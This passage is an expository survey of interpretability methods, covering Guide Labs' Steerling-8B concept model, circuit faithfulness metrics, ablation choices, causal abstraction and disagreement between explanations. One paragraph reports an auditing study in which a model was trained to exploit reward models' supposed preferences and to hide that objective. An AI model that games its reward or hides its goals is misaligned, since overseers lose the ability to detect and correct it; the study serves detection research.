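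The split is exact however good the concepts are, because R is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts. Error nodes make an attribution graph match its model in the same way. How much the concepts contribute matters more than whether the split is exact, so the team randomly dropped parts of R during training to reduce the model's reliance on it. Removing R entirely reduced the model's capability too much.

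After the main stages of training, K and U together supplied about 88% of the contributions to the output, counting both positive and negative ones. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it could be high even if the labelled ones explained little. The split also doesn't show why a concept became active. Steerling might attribute "Austin" to a concept for Texas while the layers that connected Dallas with Texas remained as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole network understandable.

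The validity condition mattered in practice. A model built around concept vectors should respond when someone adds one of those vectors to its activations, but Steerling often didn't after its first and longest stage of training. About a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers applied their vectors. The researchers attributed this to the model's lack of exposure to such interventions and added short training phases that included them. The average score for expressing the chosen concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality from 0.97 to 1.06.

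### How far it is from the frontier

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability costs little, and it ran these comparisons itself. It reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is roughly right for the base model. The gap is wider for the version that follows instructions, which is closer to what people use. The averages for the other models here come from the published scores:

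| | Steerling-8B | Other models, average | Other models, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| Instruction version, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The instruction version is about 26% below the average. The other models were also far from the frontier by the time Guide Labs published, since they include Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024.

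The team's smaller experiments are a fairer test of how the concept layer affects performance, because they compare models with and without it on the same data. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer only modestly changed how performance improved with scale. It also makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of the parameters in the smallest to 4% in Steerling. These results give good reason to think that a larger version is practical, though nobody has shown this at frontier scale.

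The two projects make different tradeoffs for explainability, largely because they make different amounts of the model readable. OpenAI's circuits explain every step of a very simple choice. Steerling can write ordinary text, but its exact account of concepts covers only the last step.

### Whether people chose the right concepts

A list of concepts drawn up before training may not match the ones a model needs. To build its list, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, grouped the tags into clusters, and had a language model name the clusters. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well the names fitted each concept's typical words. These names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

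That is decent evidence that the names describe the texts, but not that the model computes with those categories. The list is mostly topics, with some labels for tone and references to demographic groups. Many of the units Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "say a capital" or the last digit of a sum, are steps in a computation, which tagging passages could easily miss.

The designers include unlabelled concepts so that the model can represent whatever the list of labelled concepts lacks. But after training, someone has to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, which is the task this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

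A fixed list of concepts does help an auditor with a specific question. If a model has a concept for references to ethnicity, the auditor can look up exactly what that concept contributed to each word of a loan decision, without training a probe. A contribution of zero would be reassuring only if no other concept carried the same information.

### Concept leakage

Leakage happens when a concept's activation carries information that isn't part of its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. In a loan model, "stable employment" might activate at 0.8 for applicants from one ethnic group and 0.6 for applicants from another with identical work records. The reported contribution of "stable employment" would be correct, but the explanation would still mislead the applicant.

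Ordinary training encourages leakage. An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no, and the extra information helps the model predict text. To limit leakage, the team replaced the model's estimates of the labelled concepts with the correct labels, at first always and later half the time. During the next stage of training, the team reduced the share of replaced estimates to zero, because a model in use has no correct labels. The team kept a separate penalty for detecting the wrong concepts.

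The team also penalised overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, but overlap still rose sharply late in the first stage of training. It fell after the team changed the penalty, then rose again with instruction training. Even low overlap wouldn't rule out leakage, because a labelled concept can carry extra information that no unlabelled concept shares. A more direct test would be to change only the name on a loan application and see whether the activation of the "stable employment" concept changes.

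Restricting each activation to two values would leave less room for hidden information. Gao and colleagues tried this on their sparse circuits and found that it often worked. But one unit in the bracket circuit needs three values, one each for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list.

### Models already in use

For the models people use today, this view is mostly a reason for caution. Their developers didn't train them to meet either condition, and someone who adds a concept layer afterwards can't assume that the model was already using those concepts. Madsen and colleagues think developers could apply the same requirements when they fine-tune an existing model, but with weaker guarantees, because fine-tuning rearranges existing representations. Fine-tuning would also produce a different model, so its explanations wouldn't account for the old model's answers.

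Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would take much less compute than covering everything a frontier model does. They also hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger models. With either approach, researchers would still have to check that the dense model works the same way as the sparse one.

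An organisation that has to explain its decisions can follow Rudin's advice more directly by using a simpler model for the decision itself. A bank could use a language model to extract the facts from a loan application, then use a short, readable formula to decide on the loan. The bank could fully explain the formula to the applicant, but not how the language model arrived at the facts.

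## Which tests show that an explanation is faithful

A bank that used a language model to extract facts from loan applications would need a way to check explanations of what the model extracted. Researchers have developed several tests that don't rely on how plausible an explanation sounds. The easiest tests compare a label with some text, while the hardest require an analyst to predict what a model will do after a change or to find a mechanism someone else has hidden in it.

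### Labels that also fit a network with random weights

The easiest check to run is whether a unit's label fits the text on which the unit is active. Developers of sparse autoencoders rely on it heavily because a language model can run it on thousands of units. It doesn't test whether the unit affected any answer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that even a network that has learned nothing can do well on this check.

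The study used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, it compared the trained model with versions that lacked its training. One was the model before training began. Two others had their weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights, but one of these kept the trained token vectors. The study trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens for every version. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge whether marked tokens in a passage had activated the feature.

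On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The test does detect something, because a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector scored close to chance.

Random networks may yield correctly labeled features because they still start from the same vector each time they process a given word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Texas", and the label "Texas" will be correct, even though the network can't use that feature. Consistent with this, the features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

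So a high average label score is poor evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. The result doesn't undermine experiments in which changing a feature changes the answer in a sensible way, such as the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a random network gives no sensible answers. The trained model's features may still be meaningful, but this score doesn't distinguish them from features of the text itself.

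### The circuit that chooses between Mary and John

Testing whether units matter to an answer takes a detailed explanation, and researchers have tested one more than any other. GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and explained it with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main steps are these:

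1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The circuit also includes heads that help detect the repetition, backup heads that copy names when the usual heads are missing, and two heads that lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced what one head sent to the next with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

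Researchers can test whether the 26 heads are sufficient by using the faithfulness ratio that Arora and colleagues calculated for neuron circuits. They ablate all the other heads, subtract the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's, and divide the first result by the second. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's score, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10. Wang and colleagues reported this as 87%, which is 3.10 divided by 3.56. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the full ratio, which subtracts the ablated model's score from both numbers first. If that score were 0.5, for example, the result would be 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

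A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. An analyst who found only one of them would get a perfect score. They therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compared what remained:

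incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

In the parallel example, if K is the circuit that the analyst found, removing K leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model works as before. For the real circuit, the difference was small when K was a random set or a whole group of similar heads. But a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what those sets had in common.

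The MLP layers also kept running throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. The explanation doesn't cover what these layers contribute.

### From a circuit to a sentence

Most people would want the explanation in words. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, work for a master's thesis, Mahale (2026) used activation patching on 50 of these prompts to pick six heads, then had a language model describe them. In a typical explanation, GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because one head gives 66.5% of its attention to Mary and 7.0% to John.

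Mahale scored the explanations on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the cited heads' contributions as a share of the logit difference, and comprehensiveness is the share of the logit difference that disappears after ablating those heads. F1 is an average of the two scores that is high only if both are high.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
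| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Chosen by attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, which is plausible because Wang and colleagues had found such heads in this model. But backup heads don't explain why removing random heads did slightly more damage than removing the chosen ones. The perfect sufficiency score is also hard to reconcile with the patching experiment, in which the same six heads accounted for 61.4% of the logit difference.

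The language model's explanations scored 99% on a separate measure of quality, and ones from a fixed template scored 60%. This measure is based on whether the text mentions specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted word and the two names. An explanation could mention all of these and still be wrong about why the model said "Mary". The model's confidence had almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (0.009), so it didn't help identify wrong explanations either.

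The six heads were also the same for every prompt. A head outside the group appeared in 82% of the cases with low comprehensiveness, so an explanation based on averages may have missed what mattered to those answers.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on several choices about how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices without changing the circuit.

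| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ignore which tokens each head is supposed to work at | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

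The last change can greatly alter the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. The averages are 2.05 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 98%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%.

Scores for single prompts varied enormously in the real data too, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Some of this variation comes from small denominators, because the model barely preferred either name on some prompts. Still, Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. For explaining a single answer, this finding matters more than the 87%.

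Different ablations also test different claims. If researchers set activations to zero, they remove everything, including the information that the next word should be a name. If they replace activations with an average over similar sentences, that information survives, and they test only how the model chooses between names. Both are valid, but researchers should specify which claim their explanation makes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* adds that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components, so connections that nobody identified as part of a circuit can improve its results.

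The faithfulness score can also rank circuits in the wrong order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked which of each pair more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts. For circuits from four automatic methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In another set of circuits, for a task about comparing years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

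Geng and colleagues think this happens partly because ablation changes the inputs that the circuit itself receives, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work on unusual inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed. Their own measure of behaviour also relies on replacing activations, so it doesn't settle which circuit is closer to the real mechanism. But their results show that the choice between two explanations can depend on a technical setting.

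### A common benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reduces this freedom by fixing the models, prompts and replacement activations in advance. It includes the task with the two names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Methods have to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections upwards. One of its two main scores, CMD, is the average distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1 over the whole range of sizes:

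CMD = average of |1 − faithfulness|

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75, where lower is better. A score of 0.02 is strong because a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included 5% of the connections would add about 0.05 to its score from that delay alone. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits 0.74. The methods find much better circuits than chance would, though they do less well on the more realistic task.

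The other score, CPR, is the average of the ratio itself, and higher is better. It suits a search for whatever helps a model get the right answer, but it is less suitable for explanations because circuits score higher when they prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which the top entry scored 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, meaning that its circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's preference for the right name. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, whose lead on CPR came mostly from circuits that exceeded the full model's preference.

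On CMD, the competition entries improved slightly on scores that were already close to zero. The method that did best overall scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, worse than the 0.09 scored by a simple baseline from the original benchmark. Arora and colleagues later tested RelP, the method they used to find neurons for grammatical agreement, and got the best CMD scores on three Llama tasks and the second-best on two. All these scores are averages over many prompts, so they are more useful for choosing a method than for judging what it produces for one answer.

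### Explaining mistakes as well as successes

GPT-2 Small occasionally picks the wrong name. If a circuit captures how the model chooses, it should pick the same wrong name on the same prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100,000 prompts, and the model got 884 wrong. In the paper's version of the test, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes.

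On some prompts where the model didn't produce the right name, the circuit produced it, so the circuit explains an answer that the model didn't give. An average hides this failure because the model rarely makes mistakes. The failure matters in practice because people mostly ask for explanations when an answer looks wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts and added heads at 63 more positions. On a fresh set of prompts, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. When they instead added the same number of random heads at similar positions, the circuit reproduced a median of 29.3% of mistakes, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

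The object in the sentence was part of the cause. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, for example by using "snack" instead of "bone", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly explained mistakes. The object has no role in the three steps of the original account of the circuit, so a reader of that account would not expect changing it to matter.

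Some failures of this kind may come from near-ties, because a small error in a circuit can flip a close decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap between the two narrowed on several multiple-choice tasks but didn't disappear on the name task.

### Predicting what happens on new prompts

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of the bracket circuit in a sparse model to predict an error on long lists, which is a harder test than ablation. Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with the circuit for "Mary", which depends on detecting a repeated name. They expected that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away.

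| Prompts | Average logit difference | Share with the wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row is a control, which shows that the extra sentence did no harm by itself. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. But Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also saw some of the circuit's heads attend to the second "Mary", which their explanation hadn't covered, so it was right about the outcome but incomplete about the mechanism.

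Researchers can also measure how well a circuit carries over to reworded prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models (2026)* finds a circuit on one variant of a task and measures how far its faithfulness drops on the others. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on its own variant and 0.5 on a rewording, the drop is 0.4. A large drop can mean that the circuit was fitted too closely to its prompts, or that the model uses different parts for the two wordings. In the second case, the circuit may still explain the original answer well, but the analyst shouldn't describe it as the model's general method for the task.

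A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when it is specific and the analyst writes it down before the test. Predicting that the model will say "John" after an intervention tests the explanation better than predicting that removing a head will lower the score, because the first prediction could easily be wrong and the second is a nearly safe guess for any active head.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

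Causal abstraction turns this idea into a formal procedure. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the sum 17 + 25 and the hypothesis that a language model adds the way children do at school, by carrying the one.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with a variable for the carry. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the program answers 42.
2. Choose the part of the model's activations that supposedly holds the carry.
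3. In the program, replace the carry with its value from another sum. For 30 + 47 it is 0, and with that value the program answers 32.
4. In the model, copy the chosen activations from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25.
5. Record a match if the model also answers 32.

The score is the share of matches over many pairs of sums. The test is demanding because the model is unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer 32 by accident. If the model outputs 77 instead, the patch probably copied the whole answer from the other sum, not just the carry.

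Step 2 is the weak point because researchers often train an algorithm to find the activations that maximize the score, and a flexible enough algorithm can get a high score even when the hypothesis is false. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any program if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. For the task with the two names, they got a perfect score on this test with a language model that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

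This makes some recent gains harder to interpret. On MIB, directions trained for a specific variable scored best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain entries of a model's vectors. In Arad and colleagues' later competition, the only team in this part improved the scores partly by allowing nonlinear translations. The gains may be real, but a random network would be a useful control here too. MIB also excludes prompts that the model answers wrongly, so it doesn't test whether a hypothesis explains mistakes.

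Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, approaches the problem from the other side. The analyst states what each part of the model depends on, then changes everything that supposedly doesn't matter. For the name task it would go roughly like this:

1. State that the output of the heads which detect repetition depends only on where the repeated name first stood.
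2. Replace that output with the output from another sentence in which different names stand in the same places.
3. Do the same for every other part of the explanation, working back from the answer, and replace the parts that the explanation leaves out with activations from random sentences.
4. Check whether the model still does the task as well as before.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type. They replaced the output of these heads with the output the same heads produced on other sentences. When those sentences had different names in the same positions, the logit difference hardly changed. When the positions differed, it fell by almost as much as when they patched the heads that pass the information on. So the signal consists mainly of a position, not a name.

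Miller and colleagues note that full scrubbing is often impractical because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with its depth. A vague explanation can also pass the test. For example, an explanation in which every part of the model depends on every word permits no replacements, so it gets a perfect score. A high score therefore means little unless the explanation is specific. Even then, errors in different parts can cancel out in the average.

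### Patches that open an unused pathway

Most of these tests rely on patching, which can mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a case in which patching along one direction changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, A and B. A is 1 or −1 depending on which name came first, but no later layer uses it. B is always 0 on ordinary prompts, although later layers would respond if it changed. An analyst patches along the direction halfway between the A and B axes, (0.71, 0.71), by replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from another prompt.

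| | A | B | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Second prompt | −1 | 0 | −0.71 |
| First prompt after the patch | 0 | −1 | −0.71 |

The patch moves B from 0 to −1, which changes the answer. Without the patch, the model never connects A, which holds the order of the names, to B, which affects the answer. The changed answer therefore wrongly suggests that the direction carried the order of the names to the output. Copying the whole activation from the second prompt would have left B at 0 and the answer unchanged.

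This can happen in many ways in MLP layers because they usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so many patterns of neuron activity cancel out before reaching the stream. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small on the name task, and another in a test of factual recall.

In a January 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They disagreed with the word "illusion" but thought the original paper had helped the field.

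The reply casts doubt on how common the problem is, but the arithmetic is still correct. Researchers can guard against the problem with fairly little extra work by copying the whole activation as well as the single direction. They can also remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves only B, which is 0 on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

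### Models with a planted answer

Nobody knows the true mechanism, which is a problem for all these tests. Researchers can get around this by building a model whose mechanism they already know.

Methods for finding circuits can be tested on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short, known program. Miller and colleagues used two such models to check three automatic methods. In earlier work, the methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. But that circuit included a connection carrying only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Setting the connection to zero removes this information, while replacing its activation with one from another prompt of the same length preserves it. When the correct circuits were defined using the same type of ablation as the methods, all three methods recovered them perfectly. The correct circuit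 therefore depends partly on the type of ablation, even when the program is known.

Another way to test faithfulness is to train a model to follow a chosen circuit, then check whether a method can find that circuit. The MIB benchmark includes one such model and measures how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. Patching every connection separately scored 0.28, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may miss their combined effects.

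A published circuit is a poorer substitute for a planted one, because the system explaining it may already know the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on known circuits and explain each part. Its explanations often agreed with those of human experts. But when they asked Claude what it knew about the "Mary" circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. The agent had relied on evidence too, since its accuracy dropped when they scrambled the experimental results heavily enough, but agreement with a famous paper doesn't prove that a method is good.

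The experts could also be wrong. A published study described one head in another model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Expert-chosen groups of heads did better on this test than random groups, so it seems to measure something real, but it doesn't check whether the description of the shared job is right.

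Anthropic ran the best-known test with a planted objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers it had learned to expect would score well with reward models, the automated judges that developers use to score answers during training. The model learned these judges' supposed preferences from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that the judges gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

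| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches through the training data. That data contained the invented documents, so their success is only partly evidence that reading activations works. The exercise with natural language autoencoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku was stricter in this respect, because its AI agents had no access to the training data.

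Tests that plant a known mechanism in a model are the strongest available because an analyst's explanation can be shown to be wrong. Success may not carry over to ordinary models, though, because a deliberately trained mechanism may be unusually tidy or prominent. The auditing game tested whether teams could find a model's general objective rather than explain one answer. A closer test would be to train a loan model to refuse applicants from one invented postcode, mix those refusals with ordinary ones for low income, and see whether analysts could identify the reason for each.

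### A checklist for one explanation of one answer

An analyst who wants others to rely on an explanation of a single answer should be able to provide the following:

- The exact prompt, the answer that the model gave and the alternative with which the explanation compares it.
- The contribution of the named units on this prompt, with its sign, and the size of what remains unexplained.
- A run in which only the named units work normally and the model still gives the same answer, including when that answer is wrong.
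- The effect of removing the named units, together with any known backups.
- The same two results under a second kind of ablation, or a reason why only one kind fits the question.
- The results for an equal number of randomly chosen units.
- Predictions, written down beforehand, for several rewordings of the prompt. At least one should change the answer to a specific alternative, and at least one should leave it alone.
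- For any patch along a single direction, the result of copying the whole activation.
- A record of how often the same method finds planted causes in a comparable model, and how often it reports causes that aren't there.

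## Whether two analyses of the same answer agree

An explanation can pass demanding tests even when a competing explanation of the same answer passes them too. Nobody would notice unless a second analyst explained the answer separately.

### One small network, two stories

Suppose a network checks whether two documents agree about a loan applicant's job. Input a is 1 if her application form mentions a job and 0 if it doesn't. Input b is the same for her tax record. The network should flag the application if exactly one of the documents mentions a job, a rule that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. It has four neurons:

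n1 = max(0, a + b)

n2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

n3 = max(0, a − b)

n4 = max(0, b − a)

It flags the application if the following score is above 0.5:

score = n1 − 2 × n2 + n3 + n4

One analyst keeps n1 and n2, ablates the rest, and concludes that the network counts the documents that mention a job and flags a count of one. Another analyst keeps n3 and n4 and concludes that the network compares the documents to find a job that appears in only one. Both circuits have two neurons and give the right answer on all four ordinary inputs. The last two rows of the table are unusual inputs, covered later.

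| a | b | Score from counting (n1, n2) | Score from comparing (n3, n4) | Score of whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 10 | −8 | 10 | 2 |

This disagreement is fairly easy to resolve. Each circuit supplies only half of the network's score on a flagged application, so both analysts should be able to see that they have missed something.

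The counting circuit contains a harder ambiguity. If n1 and n2 are treated as simply on or off, the output could mean either "n1 is on and n2 is off" or "exactly one of them is on". The two descriptions differ only when n2 is on and n1 is off, and no input produces that state. A researcher could force it, and the score of −2 would favour the first description, but a network's response to a state it never enters is weak evidence about how it normally works.

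### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that made no mistakes. For each circuit they kept, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted both its activations and the gates before it.

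Researchers found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with each of two algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like its variables when the researchers swapped activations between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

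The totals probably overstate the number of different explanations. Two interpretations count separately even if they differ by a single gate, and some of those differences may be as slight as the one between the two descriptions of the counting circuit. But no network had just one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had more. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of fits between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700.

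Stricter requirements helped to different degrees. One set of networks averaged 107,000 circuit interpretations but only 2.7 algorithms that passed the swapping test. This suggests that interventions rule out many explanations, although the two searches covered different candidates. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits, but each remaining circuit had so many more interpretations that the total rose to 285,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one.

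Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That seems fair, though language models have to do far more than four tasks at once, which may leave fewer valid circuits to choose from.

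### Why more inputs don't settle it

Four inputs are a weak test, so an obvious next step is to try unusual ones. In the loan example, when both inputs are 0.7, the counting circuit flags the application, as the whole network does, but the comparing circuit doesn't. When the inputs are 0 and 10, only the comparing circuit matches the network. Which circuit looks better therefore depends on which unusual inputs the analyst chooses.

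Experiments with trained XOR networks encountered the same difficulty in 2026. Several circuits were perfect on the four ordinary inputs, and some had the same number of connections. With noisy inputs, the two best were nearly tied. One seemed to follow the network's score more closely, but the other matched its yes-or-no answers slightly more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10, didn't separate the two either. In a network trained without noise, the circuits differed more, but one did better on noisy inputs and another on inputs outside the training range.

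An analyst can keep widening the range of inputs tested, but there will always be inputs outside it. Even agreement on every input would not be enough to identify the computation, because two different computations can always produce the same outputs. The analyst also has to examine the steps between input and output.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

Analysts who trace answers through learned features can also disagree because training a dictionary of features starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random start. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that average similarity was as high as possible, once for the features' reading vectors and once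 for their writing vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. The two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one. With nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

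The unshared features had less accurate labels on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. An analyst using only the second dictionary might never learn that the model represents such citations separately.

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, which weakens the hope that they will converge on the model's true units. Longer training increased the overlap. Older autoencoders that penalise feature strength also had more overlap than the newer TopK kind, so some of the recent gains in accuracy may have come with a loss of stability. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, by contrast, about nine in ten of the features that copied single neurons recurred.

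These percentages don't measure how often two explanations of an answer would conflict. One dictionary might have a single "San Francisco" feature where the other has three narrower ones, and one-to-one matching could count all four as unshared. Two analysts could then draw different graphs and still agree that San Francisco mattered.

Researchers have tried to make dictionaries more stable. In 2024, Luke Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders together from different starting points and rewarded them for learning similar features. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced Archetypal SAE for image models. It requires each feature's direction to be a blend of real activations, which limits the directions training can produce. Good performance alone is not enough, because functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns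 of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Stability can also come merely from shared settings. Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers. Similarly, two analysts who download the same dictionary will agree more than they should.

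### When the map does the computing

Causal abstraction is meant to be a stricter test, because it requires a network to respond to swapped activations as a hypothesised program responds to swapped variables. But the researcher has to supply the mapping between the activations and the program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping is unrestricted, any program for a task fits practically any network that performs it.

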